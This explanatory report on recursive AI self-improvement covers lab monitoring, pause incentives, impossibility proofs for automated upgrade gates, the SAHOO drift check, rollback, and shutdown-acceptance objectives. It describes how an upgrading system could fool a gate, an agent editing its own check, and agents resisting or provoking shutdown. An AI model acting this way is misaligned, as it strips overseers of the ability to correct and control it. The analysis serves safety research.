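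The loop still depends on people. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Scribner reports that a September 2026 paper also found that the feedback loops in AI development did not yet amount to recursive self-improvement. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation of METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that AI will take over the remaining human contributions as easily as it took over the earlier ones.

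John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, doubts that using AI to develop AI is new. He told the Associated Press that people have for years used each generation of models to write code for the next, and that attempts to have models improve AI systems on their own have brought small gains and no big creative leaps. Other critics, according to Scribner, see the recent figures mainly as a sign of automated coding. METR's results are evidence against the view that automated coding makes little difference to the pace of progress, but they don't show whether AI can supply the ideas that people still contribute. Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress because they favour tasks that are easy to check.

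Researchers at the leading companies take recursive self-improvement more seriously than academics do. Interviewees quoted by The Attack Surface, a newsletter, suggested that this is partly because people who believe in the technology are more likely to join the companies building it. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But company researchers also see unreleased models and internal data that academics cannot.

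### Stopping an agent and stopping a company

Anthropic can stop individual actions by its agents because an online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked at least 21,000 of them, about one in 47,000.

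A second monitor reviews the agents' activity afterwards. It flags one or two in every 1,000 transcripts for further automated review, or about 100,000 a week. Around 50 a week go to a person, which implies that people examine roughly one transcript in every one to two million.

People could not read much more than that, and most of the transcripts are probably unremarkable. But the monitors now largely determine what people see. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors block too little. To distinguish the two, Anthropic would have to report how many violations the monitors miss, which it could estimate by planting some itself. A weakness of the ISO/IEC definition is that it would count an AI as controlled even if only another AI supervised it, and automated monitoring at this scale comes close to that.

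Stopping a single action leaves the research programme running. To stop the programme, executives have to halt training or withdraw models from research, and they need an agreed sign for when to do so. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research, but it is hard to tell when the company crosses it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading its findings on acceleration that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy.

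If experts with unusual access to internal data can only narrow the rate of acceleration to between 1.3 and 3, no one can reliably tell when it passes 2. A company under pressure to continue can cite the lower end of the range without saying anything false.

METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July and two more between August and October. Anthropic's staff could have acted on the data sooner, but the public learned of a possible warning from the July models only after Anthropic had trained two more.

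Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would help others go faster and increase the risks METR is concerned about. The evidence that would best justify slowing down may indeed be the most useful to a rival, but without it the public has to rely on METR's judgement. McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis and explain where it stood against its safety policy.

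### Why a company may not pause alone

In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a commitment to pause training if it could not keep the risks under control. It explained that slowing down alone would achieve little while its competitors pressed ahead, according to the Chinese technology site 天极网's *AI造AI！巨头预警的递归自我提升到底是什么？*

A simple game with invented numbers shows how far this reasoning holds. Two companies each decide whether to pause. The table gives the first company's payoffs, including its share of any harm from unsafe AI, and the second company's payoffs are symmetric.

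| | Second company pauses | Second company continues |
|---|---|---|
| First company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| First company continues | 2 or 4 | 1 |

Both companies do better if both pause than if both continue. But if the second company continues, the first gets a payoff of 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing, so it continues. Anthropic made this argument in February.

Suppose two companies each value a joint pause at 3. If racing ahead alone is worth 2, each would rather pause when the other does, and needs only convincing evidence that the other has stopped. If racing ahead alone is worth 4, even perfect evidence is not enough, because each company would do better by breaking the agreement. Holding them to it would then take a penalty of more than 1.

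Both cases therefore require verification, but it is enough only in the first. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development. This fits the game, since Anthropic was asking for conditions under which pausing would no longer mean falling behind.

The argument for continuing is weaker than it looks if a company that pauses alone has a payoff above 0. It can still sell its existing models, and its example might persuade other companies to pause or give governments a reason to act. It would lose customers only as rivals' models became better than its own. But all the companies can argue for continuing at the same time, each citing the others, and they will all continue even if they would all prefer a general pause.

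A stock market listing also gives more people a reason to oppose a pause, because investors who buy shares expecting rapid growth will lose money if the company slows down. As of early November 2026, Anthropic planned to go public later that month, in what could be the largest initial public offering ever. A company may be hardest to stop when it is improving fastest, like the growing agent that had the most to lose from shutdown.

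The listing also made some critics suspicious of Anthropic's warnings. 天极网 reports the view that the June statement was publicity before the listing or an attempt to hold back competitors. Anthropic may have had mixed motives, but that doesn't settle whether the warning was right. METR's estimate provides some independent support for the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, though the redactions weaken it.

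### Proposed limits

In July 2026, staff from competing companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, in case this became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers from Meta and Google DeepMind (Fortune, 2026).

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on companies to improve their models more slowly. According to @IT's *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは*, he wrote that recursive self-improvement was already beginning across the industry, including at Anthropic, and could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. He also warned of groups of misaligned agents attacking computers across the internet, and of models deceiving their human or automated evaluators.

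He also worries that frequent retraining makes it harder to keep up with filtering data, isolating models and monitoring them, so people are more likely to set something up wrongly or miss a problem. This could happen even if no model is hostile. The bottleneck in code review makes the danger plausible, because model output is already growing faster than people can check it.

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported Amodei's call. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to embed independent evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also expected its published figures to change if companies coordinated on pacing. Evaluators can help establish whether a company is keeping an agreement, but their presence doesn't slow AI development.

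On 21 September, national leaders and ministers from 20 countries, together with the president of the European Commission, published a joint statement, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They called for AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control, and made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.
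- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN member states should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring countries together when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

The statement doesn't mention recursive self-improvement or define the thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the statement does not directly propose a slowdown. Testing before deployment would come too late for some of the risks discussed here, because a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, were not among the original signatories.

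Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the statement but thought it did not go far enough. In *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), he urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately and keep the limits until research had made it safe. He opposed giving the companies any legal shield from liability. He also called for investment in hardware verification, technology that could support a future agreement involving China and the US.

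Brakel's proposal addresses the research process directly, unlike the leaders' statement, but regulators would need to define which uses of AI it covers. A ban on all AI assistance would include tools that programmers have used for years, while a ban on fully autonomous development would, by Anthropic's figures, not yet affect any of the work the company measured.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, has started a project on this problem with an initial $875,000 grant. It says there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's available measurements suggest three possible signals, each with a drawback.

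| Possible signal | Latest finding | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads | 26% | The company's own models do the rating |
| Rate of capability gains compared with the past | About 2 times | The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 |
| Research tasks completed with no human involvement | None | The signal may come too late to prepare safeguards |

A regulator could combine them, for instance by requiring closer outside monitoring when either of the first two rises sharply and a halt when the third appears in important work. Imprecise measurements would be good enough for the monitoring requirement, because a false alarm would lead only to extra monitoring. A halt would need much better evidence, and companies would have a strong reason to dispute it.

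### Objections to slowing down

Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang both disagreed with Amodei's call. Trump had promised not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). In the game, someone who thinks the danger is small and the benefits are large would value both companies continuing more than both pausing. There would then be no conflict between what each company wants and what is best for both, so they would not need an agreement.

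In *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, a Harvard Gazette interview, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain describes a more careful case against acting early. Sceptics see today's systems as matching patterns in past work and doubt that they can make the conceptual leaps that improvement requires. They also object that some arguments for danger are circular. For example, if superintelligence is defined as the ability to outwit people, it follows trivially that people could not control it.

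Zittrain has generally favoured letting a technology develop and dealing with problems as they arise, an attitude he credits with making the internet and Wikipedia possible. He is much less certain that it suits AI. The approach depends on people being able to reverse course after discovering a problem. He thinks ways to do this might exist, but people might be unwilling to use them because cheap superintelligence would offer advances that were hard to give up.

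METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, which supports the view that an immediate halt was unnecessary. It is weaker support for waiting until the danger is clear, because dependence on the models grows in the meantime. If Claude led most of Anthropic's research, withdrawing it would stop most of that research, including much of the safety work. In a sample week in July 2026, safety work already accounted for about 12% of the computing power used for AI-driven research, compared with about 6% of that used for AI research as a whole. To keep the option of stopping, a company would need enough people who could run the safety work without the models.

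## Automated checks that approve or reject each upgrade

When a system proposes upgrades faster than people can review them, its developers need an automated way to decide which ones to adopt. They usually use an acceptance gate, which is a test suite, a reward model (a model trained to score outputs) or an AI reviewer that accepts or rejects each proposed change to the system's code, prompts, tools or parameters. If the change is accepted, the new version replaces the old one and proposes the next change.

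An automated check can err by accepting an upgrade that is no better or by rejecting one that is better. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automated check can avoid both errors for every possible upgrade.

### A program that defeats any gate

Let p be the current program, q the proposed replacement and J the true score, meaning whatever the developers care about and not merely a measurement of it. The replacement is an improvement if J(q) > J(p). The gate V examines both programs and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. It must always return an answer. A perfect gate would have two properties:

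- *Soundness:* if V(p, q) = 1, then J(q) > J(p), so the gate accepts only improvements.
- *Completeness:* if J(q) > J(p), then V(p, q) = 1, so the gate accepts every improvement.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. A gate that rejects everything is sound, and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

The proof uses a simple true score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0. Otherwise it scores 0.

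1. Suppose a gate is both sound and complete. Let the current program p output 0, so J(p) = 0.
2. Write a program q that contains the gate's code and has access to its own code. When q runs, it first calculates V(p, q), the gate's verdict on q itself.
3. If the verdict is to accept, q outputs 0. If the verdict is to reject, q outputs 1.
4. If the gate accepts q, then J(q) = 0 and q is no better than p. The gate is not sound.
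5. If the gate rejects q, then J(q) = 1 and q is an improvement. The gate is not complete.

Since the gate must either accept or reject q, it cannot be both sound and complete. The second step relies on Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, which guarantees that programs like q exist. The third step works because the gate always finishes. If it could run forever, so could q.

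The result holds for any score that depends only on what a program does, not on how its code is written, as long as one program can score higher than another. Success rates on a benchmark and expected reward both qualify.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Under that 1953 result, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Rice's theorem also applies to control, because obeying every valid request to stop is a property of behaviour. The new proof adds explicit instructions for building a program that is good if rejected and bad if accepted.

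An upgrading system could do something similar without the gate's source code. It could submit test questions to an AI reviewer, learn from which earlier proposals passed, or learn to predict the reviewer's verdicts from its comments.

### Searching for one improvement, or flipping coins

Developers might settle for a search program that returns one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains any, rather than require a correct verdict on every proposal. Moser and colleagues let this program read the code that generates the list, but require it to choose from the list or report that it found no improvement.

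The same kind of trick defeats it. The generator proposes q first and then only copies of p. q runs the search program and outputs 0 if the search chooses q, and 1 otherwise. If the search chooses q, then q is no better than p. If it doesn't, q is an improvement, so the search was wrong to report nothing or return a copy of p.

Adding randomness does not make a reliable gate possible if the gate must always finish, even though q could no longer predict a single verdict. Suppose a coin-flipping gate accepts each improvement with a probability of at least 2/3 and anything else with a probability of at most 1/3. If it finishes after every sequence of coin flips, there are only finitely many sequences to consider for any given p and q. Another program could try them all, calculate the exact probability of acceptance, and accept whenever it was at least 1/2. That program would be a perfect gate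 without randomness, which the first theorem rules out.

Keeping the gate secret is more useful in practice, because a system that knows nothing about the gate cannot deliberately build a program that defeats it. Such a program still exists, so secrecy does not restore the guarantee. The protection also weakens as the system learns from the gate's decisions.

### Time limits, and what they leave out

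Most practical gates limit how long a test can run. Let J_T be the score a program earns within T steps, so that a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 in that time. If the generator also makes a limited number of proposals and has a limited time to produce each one, a search program can run every proposal and compare the scores. It accepts only proposals that improve J_T, and it finds one if the generator produces any.

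The program q no longer works because it runs out of time. It would have to run the whole search to get the verdict, and the search runs each candidate for up to T steps. If T is 1,000 and there are 20 candidates, the search could take more than 20,000 steps. The limit stops q long before it can compute its output, so q scores 0.

But the guarantee now covers only the bounded score. Moser and colleagues show how a chain of upgrades can go wrong. In the version of their example below, a benchmark has ten tasks and a time limit. The original program solves all ten, but too slowly for any to count. Each upgrade makes the program solve one task fast enough to count but removes its ability to solve another.

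| Upgrades accepted | Solved in time (measured score) | Solved too late | Not solved | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts all five upgrades, and each decision is correct by the gate's own measure. The measured score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. No upgrade refers to the gate or involves deception. A sealed audit with the same time limit would not reveal the loss either, because hiding the questions from the system doesn't change what the test leaves out.

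Rerunning the benchmark with a longer limit would reveal it immediately. Moser and colleagues therefore suggest short tests in every round and longer ones from time to time. They do not say how much a system could lose between the longer tests if it adapted to the test schedule.

### What the theorem means for real gates

The theorem rules out a gate that judges every possible program correctly, but not reliable gates for narrow kinds of upgrade. It also doesn't predict how often a particular gate will fail. Real gates have time limits, so the proof does not apply to them directly. The chain of upgrades is probably a more important problem for developers, because it can arise with ordinary programs and limited time.

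A gate that rejects every upgrade it is unsure about can avoid approving bad ones, but it will miss some improvements. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, for example, accepts a rewrite only after proving it useful. Moser and colleagues prove that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. A program could list everything the gate would ever accept by working through every possible proof, but no program can list every real improvement. It would sometimes have to confirm that an old program will never output 1, and a program that is still running might yet do so.

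Automated checks are worthwhile for control because each rejection leaves operators with a version they already know. However, a company with a growth target has a reason to loosen the checks.

Even a reliable automated check protects only the properties its score measures. The Darwin Gödel Machine's loop, for example, checked for safety only if its benchmark did. Developers who want upgraded systems to remain controllable have to test controllability separately and reject any upgrade that fails, however much its score has improved.

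Ordinary test suites are far from sound. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment on a small coding agent. The repository's existing tests rejected only 25.3% of revisions that changed the agent's behaviour. Purpose-built test suites rejected 59.9%, and wrongly rejected 4.0% of revisions that left its behaviour unchanged. Not every change in behaviour is harmful, but a suite that misses 40% of them could easily miss a harmful one. Tests that an agent writes for itself are even weaker evidence. In another study the survey describes, such tests kept giving favourable results while performance on protected tests fell.

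Small error rates also add up. Suppose a gate accepts only 1% of harmful upgrades and its mistakes are independent. After 200 harmful proposals, the chance that it has accepted at least one is about 87%. One remedy, which the survey attributes to a method called SGM, is to divide a fixed error allowance among all the decisions. For example, a gate could allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first decision, 1.25% on the second, and half as much each time after. The total chance of error would never exceed 5%, however long the loop ran. But each decision would need stronger evidence than the last, and so more testing, and the 5% limit would still depend on the tests measuring the right thing.

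### SAHOO: stopping when the outputs drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues built a practical safeguard against gradual change (*SAHOO*, 2026). In each cycle, a language model answers a task, an evaluation turns the result into feedback, and the model tries again with a revised prompt. SAHOO compares each new answer with the first one as well as the previous one, because changes that are each too small to cause concern can add up to a large one.

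The comparison produces a Goal Drift Index, a weighted sum of four measures between 0 and 1:

index = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary.

The first measure uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The second tracks how the spread of recent answers has shifted, the third compares features such as length and formatting, and the fourth compares word frequencies. The loop stops if the index passes a threshold of 0.44. Sahoo and colleagues fitted the threshold and the weights to human judgements of which answers had drifted substantially.

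Two further checks run alongside it. One measures the fraction of explicit constraints the answer satisfies, such as valid Python syntax or no invented facts. The other estimates the risk that quality will fall below its earlier best. The loop also stops after 20 cycles, or when quality has changed by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row.

Sahoo and colleagues tested SAHOO with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 63 tasks of each of three kinds.

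| Tasks | Quality at start | Quality at end | Average drift index | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthful answers | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Performance improved by 18.3% on code and 16.8% on maths, with no constraint violations. It improved by only 3.8% on truthfulness, where 91 of the 170 violations were fabrications. Automated checks can easily verify the constraints for code and maths, but they may miss an invented fact in a fluent answer. This suggests that such safeguards work best when developers can state exactly what they want to preserve, which they can rarely do for an agent's willingness to accept correction.

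The experiment does not establish that SAHOO caused the good results, because Sahoo and colleagues did not run the same loop without it. They only expect that an unguarded loop would have drifted more. The averages also hide a lot of variation. For code, the threshold is only one standard deviation above the average, so some tasks probably crossed it. The paper also gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and about 91% in another, and the size of the calibration set as both 6 tasks and 18.

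The index measures how much the answers have changed, not whether they have become worse. Its formula for meaning gives only 0.5 to two texts with unrelated embeddings, which adds 0.19 to the index. An answer could change its subject completely and stay below 0.44 if the other three measures rose only a little. Inserting the word "not" could reverse an answer's meaning but might hardly change the index. A harmless change of format, however, could add up to 0.21.

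The rule for constraints is also weak. The loop stops immediately only if a cycle has "zero constraint preservation", which by the paper's formula means the answer satisfies none of its constraints. An answer that broke one important constraint and satisfied four others would score 0.8, so the loop would continue, though the next prompt would mention the violation.

SAHOO is best understood as a lightweight check for unintended drift. Sahoo and colleagues call the framework necessary but insufficient. It cannot detect problems already present in the first version, and a system designed to evade it might succeed. Their loop also revised prompts and answers without retraining the model, so the results provide little evidence about systems that change their own parameters.

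### Undoing an upgrade and what it left behind

Since no gate catches every bad upgrade, operators need a way to reverse accepted upgrades. Sahoo and colleagues recommend saving a checkpoint at every cycle, logging every decision and having people review the logs every 10 to 20 cycles. That interval looks too long given their results, because drift crossed the threshold after an average of 4.5 cycles in the 16 tasks that failed to converge. The automatic stop would therefore have to work without help from a reviewer.

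Restoring a checkpoint may also leave part of the problem in place. Suppose version 12 of an agent adds a bad instruction, version 14 copies it into a shared library of skills, and the operators discover it at version 20. They restore version 11, which predates the mistake, but if that version loads skills from the shared library, it picks up the bad instruction.

In an experiment that Pu and colleagues describe, Roesner and Kohno planted misleading tasks in the benchmark for Hyperagents, a system that can modify the procedure that improves it. The tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, which normally trigger a warning. In response, the system added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further improvement on a clean benchmark. The instruction disappeared when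 the researchers used a benchmark that explicitly penalised the flaw.

Operators therefore need to remove both the source of a bad change and anything derived from it. Pu and colleagues recommend recording where each component came from, its parent versions, which version a reviewer approved, what permissions it has and what depends on it. In the example above, operators could use those records to trace the bad instruction in version 12 to the copy in the skill library, then remove both. The records have to cover memories, tools and saved files as well as code and model parameters, because any of these can change what the running system does.

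Restoring an agent's old code cannot undo some of its actions, such as sending an email, making a payment or delegating a task to another system. Operators can limit the damage by requiring approval before such actions, or by keeping a new version isolated until it has passed longer tests. A restored version also has to pass the current tests before it runs, because the permission experiments showed that a version that was once safe may no longer be safe.

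### Stricter approval for changes to the gate

An ordinary upgrade affects one version and its descendants, but a change to the improvement procedure affects every later proposal, and a change to the gate affects every later decision. Suppose a gate accepts 1% of harmful upgrades, and a careless revision raises this to 20%. Of the next 50 harmful proposals, about 10 would get through on average, instead of 0.5. Test results might even appear to improve, because a more lenient gate also scores upgrades higher.

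Pu and colleagues illustrate the difference with three versions of a coding agent. The first adds an instruction to run tests before submitting code, the second changes how it selects examples for its own training, and the third changes the procedure that revises those selection rules. Each may involve editing a few lines of text, but the third changes how the system learns to improve from then on.

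They recommend that a proposed upgrade be unable to modify final approval, the highest level of permissions or the power to restore old versions. A system may suggest a new safeguard but should not be the only one to approve it. They infer this rule from known cases of tampering and have not tested it. Still, it follows almost directly from the purpose of a gate, because passing a test would not be evidence of anything if the upgrade could rewrite the test.

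One workable division, based on their argument, would be as follows.

| Proposed change | Test before adoption | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| A tool, prompt or skill | Current tests for performance and safety, with a working rollback | The automated gate |
| The improvement procedure | Compare the upgrades that the old and new procedures produce from the same starting point, with the same budget | A person, after seeing the comparison |
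| The gate, logs, permissions, stop or rollback controls | Score the same saved versions with the old and new gates and an independent test; repeat the stop and rollback tests | People whose authority the system cannot change |

Researchers rarely carry out the comparison in the second row. According to a review that Pu and colleagues cite, only 4 of the 26 studies of recursive self-improvement that claimed to have improved an improvement procedure compared the old and new procedures from the same starting point and with the same budget. In the other 22, the apparent benefit could have come from a better starting system or more computing time.

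The theorem does not apply to human approval, because a gate that consults a person is not purely automatic. Moser and colleagues regard this as a reason to base some decisions on judgement from outside the loop. But a reviewer who relies on an agent's own experiments, scores and reports may still approve a false result, and Pu and colleagues report that some attempts to game an evaluation got past auditors who had the full record and reran tests on held-out data. Reviewers need some evidence from outside the system and time to examine it, which is a good reason to leave routine upgrades to the automated gate and save human attention for the changes in the last two rows.

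Operators can apply such a rule only if they classify each change by what it affects rather than by the type of file it edits. For example, a Darwin Gödel Machine agent removed its tool-use markers through an edit that looked like an ordinary change to its own code but in effect changed the automated check.

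## Objectives designed to make shutdown acceptable

An acceptance gate can reject a bad upgrade, but it doesn't change any reason the system has to resist being stopped. Developers could try to remove that reason by choosing a different objective. According to *The Law of Stop*, engineers have made real progress on the problem of resistance but do not yet have a robust solution.

The examples below use invented numbers to apply each proposal to the growing agent from the earlier shutdown examples. The agent is rewarded for signed progress and expects its score to rise from 100 to 110 and then to 121. Shutdown is worth 0, so stopping now would forfeit 21 points. The agent can also build a successor that would add 50 points. Making the successor as willing to stop as the agent itself takes extra work and reduces the gain to 49, so the agent needs a reason to give up that point. The examples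 assume that the agent pursues the objective its designers chose, which training doesn't guarantee.

### Compensating the agent for shutdown

The 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues explored *utility indifference*, which pays the agent for whatever it would lose by shutting down. As Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, describe it, the agent has a normal utility function that applies unless someone presses the shutdown button, and a shutdown utility function that applies if someone does. The designers add an amount to the second so that the agent expects the same total either way:

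compensation = expected normal utility if nobody presses − expected shutdown utility if someone does.

Here that is 21 − 0 = 21. As in the earlier button example, the chance of a press is 10% if the agent tries to prevent one, 50% if it leaves the button alone, and 90% if it tries to cause one.

| Expected reward | Prevent | Leave alone | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | 18.9 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
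| Compensation of 20 | 20.9 | 20.5 | 20.1 |
| Compensation of 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Compensation of 22 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 21.9 |

If the reward for shutdown is exactly 21 points, even a small disadvantage to interfering would make the agent leave the button alone. The agent resists shutdown if the reward is one point too low and seeks it if the reward is one point too high. A fixed reward would soon be wrong for an improving agent, because each discovery changes what it expects to gain next. The formula avoids this by using the agent's current expectations, but Goldstein and Robinson think training an agent with such a precise balance would be considerably harder than training one that simply wants to shut down.

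The formula can also reward an agent for provoking its own shutdown. Suppose a project will gain either 40 points or nothing, with equal probability, and the agent learns the outcome before its operators do. Its expected gain is initially 20 points. If it gets the operators to press the button only when the project has failed, the expected gain given no press rises to 40, and so does the compensation for a press. The agent then receives 40 points whatever happens. Setting the compensation to what that particular project would have gained without the press removes the incentive, but someone then has to estimate that amount.

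Utility indifference has little effect on performance, since the agent works normally until someone presses the button. Its main weakness is that the agent has no incentive to keep the button working. If maintaining the button slowed its progress even slightly, the agent would let it break. Operators could maintain the button themselves, but they would have to notice each time the agent's other work damaged it.

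The same weakness affects successors. The compensation covers only a button press that stops this agent, so the agent has no reason to build an indifferent successor that scores 49 points instead of one without indifference that scores 50. The agent would also accept a rewrite of its own code that removed the indifference and added a point of progress. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that people can repeatedly interrupt certain learning algorithms without distorting what they learn, but the result holds only in the long run.

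### Deferring because people may know better

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the *off-switch game* in 2017. In it, an agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. It can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who then either lets it act or switches it off. To apply this to the example agent, its designers would have to replace its objective with satisfying the operators' preferences, and the agent would treat progress only as evidence of what those preferences are.

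Suppose another round of self-improvement is worth +10 to the operators if it goes as they hope and −20 if it produces a system they cannot manage. The operators can tell in advance which will happen, but the agent cannot. The last column of the table assumes the operators decide wrongly 10% of the time.

| Agent's confidence that the round is good | Act at once | Do nothing | Defer, operators never err | Defer, operators err 10% of the time |
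|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

At 80% confidence, deferring is worth twice as much to the agent as acting, because the operators block the bad rounds. The advantage shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. If the operators sometimes err, the agent does better by acting without them once its confidence passes about 94.7%. This is a particular problem for an improving agent, because it would get better at learning about its operators.

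*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that an AI agent always stays under supervision if the person supervising it is fully rational. If the person's rationality is limited, the agent will stay under supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about what the person wants. A system that learns a single best guess doesn't meet this condition. The condition is not sufficient, because an agent can represent its uncertainty correctly and still be too certain to defer.

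They also find that a common training method can make people look less rational than they are. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers, even when people cannot compare them. People forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, which the agent would treat as a mistake. Letting them say that they cannot compare the answers would prevent this error.

Thorstad replied to worries about resistance to shutdown by arguing that a shutdown request is itself evidence of danger. How much this helps depends on the agent's confidence and on the stakes.

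| Confidence before the request | Harm if the round is bad | Confidence after the request | Expected value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −20 | 31% | −10.8 |
| 99% | −20 | 92% | +7.5 |
| 99% | −500 | 92% | −32.5 |

The confident agent overrides the request if the possible harm is moderate but obeys it if the harm would be severe. This behaviour supports Thorstad's claim about catastrophes, provided the agent recognises how bad the outcome could be. It gives less assurance that the agent will accept ordinary corrections, which operators need far more often.

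Deference also takes time, so an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day could ask its operators about only a few of them. If each consultation lowers the agent's payoff by one point, an agent that is 95% confident gains nothing by consulting even perfect operators.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving shutdown instructions *lexical priority*, so the agent compares its options by obedience first and considers progress only to break ties. If it has been told to stop, it prefers stopping with no further progress to continuing, whether continuing would gain 21 or a million. The priority depends on the instruction, so the agent has no reason to shut down when nobody has asked. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule is hard to learn from examples of people's preferences. Absolute priority could also make an agent useless, because if it can always make disobedience slightly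 less likely, it might spend all its time doing that.

An agent that wants to satisfy its operators has a reason to put extra resources into building a successor that shares this goal. But the successor could share the goal and still not defer to the operators. For example, an agent that is 80% confident about what its operators want defers to them even though they occasionally make mistakes, while a successor that has studied them longer and is 99% confident does not. Operators therefore cannot rely on the original agent's behaviour when they assess its successor.

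### No preference about how long to run

Utility indifference requires an exact balance, which Thornley (2025) calls a knife edge in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*. He instead recommends incomplete preferences, where an agent prefers one run to another only if both are the same length. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

He defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. His example is someone who chooses at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always prefers mint with chips to plain mint. Under POST, the example agent prefers a gain of 21 to a gain of 15 when both are over two periods. It has no preference between either of these and a gain of 10 over one period, however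 large the two-period gain becomes.

Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, leads an agent to act as if it were certain that it could not affect its chance of shutdown at any moment. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested language models for this behaviour in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. In one prompt, they asked a model to summarise a legal case and offered it a chance to delay shutdown by writing a script, though doing so would lower the quality of its work.

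| Choice | Score if shutdown comes early | Score if shutdown comes late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 3 (65% chance) | 9 (35% chance) | 5.10 |
| Write the script | 1 (25% chance) | 7 (75% chance) | 5.50 |

An agent that maximises its expected score writes the script, but a neutral agent declines to write it because the script lowers its score whether shutdown comes early or late.

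To train neutrality, Cullen and colleagues ran each agent through a series of 32 attempts at the same task and reduced its reward for repeating the same running time. The reward on attempt i was

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × (score / best possible score for that running time),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, n is how often the agent has already chosen that running time, and k is the number of running times available. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two running times, and the agent has chosen the longer one four times in a row. On the fifth attempt, a perfect long run earns 0.81 and a perfect short run earns 1.23. The agent cannot remember its earlier choices, so it cannot simply alternate, and its best policy is to choose at random.

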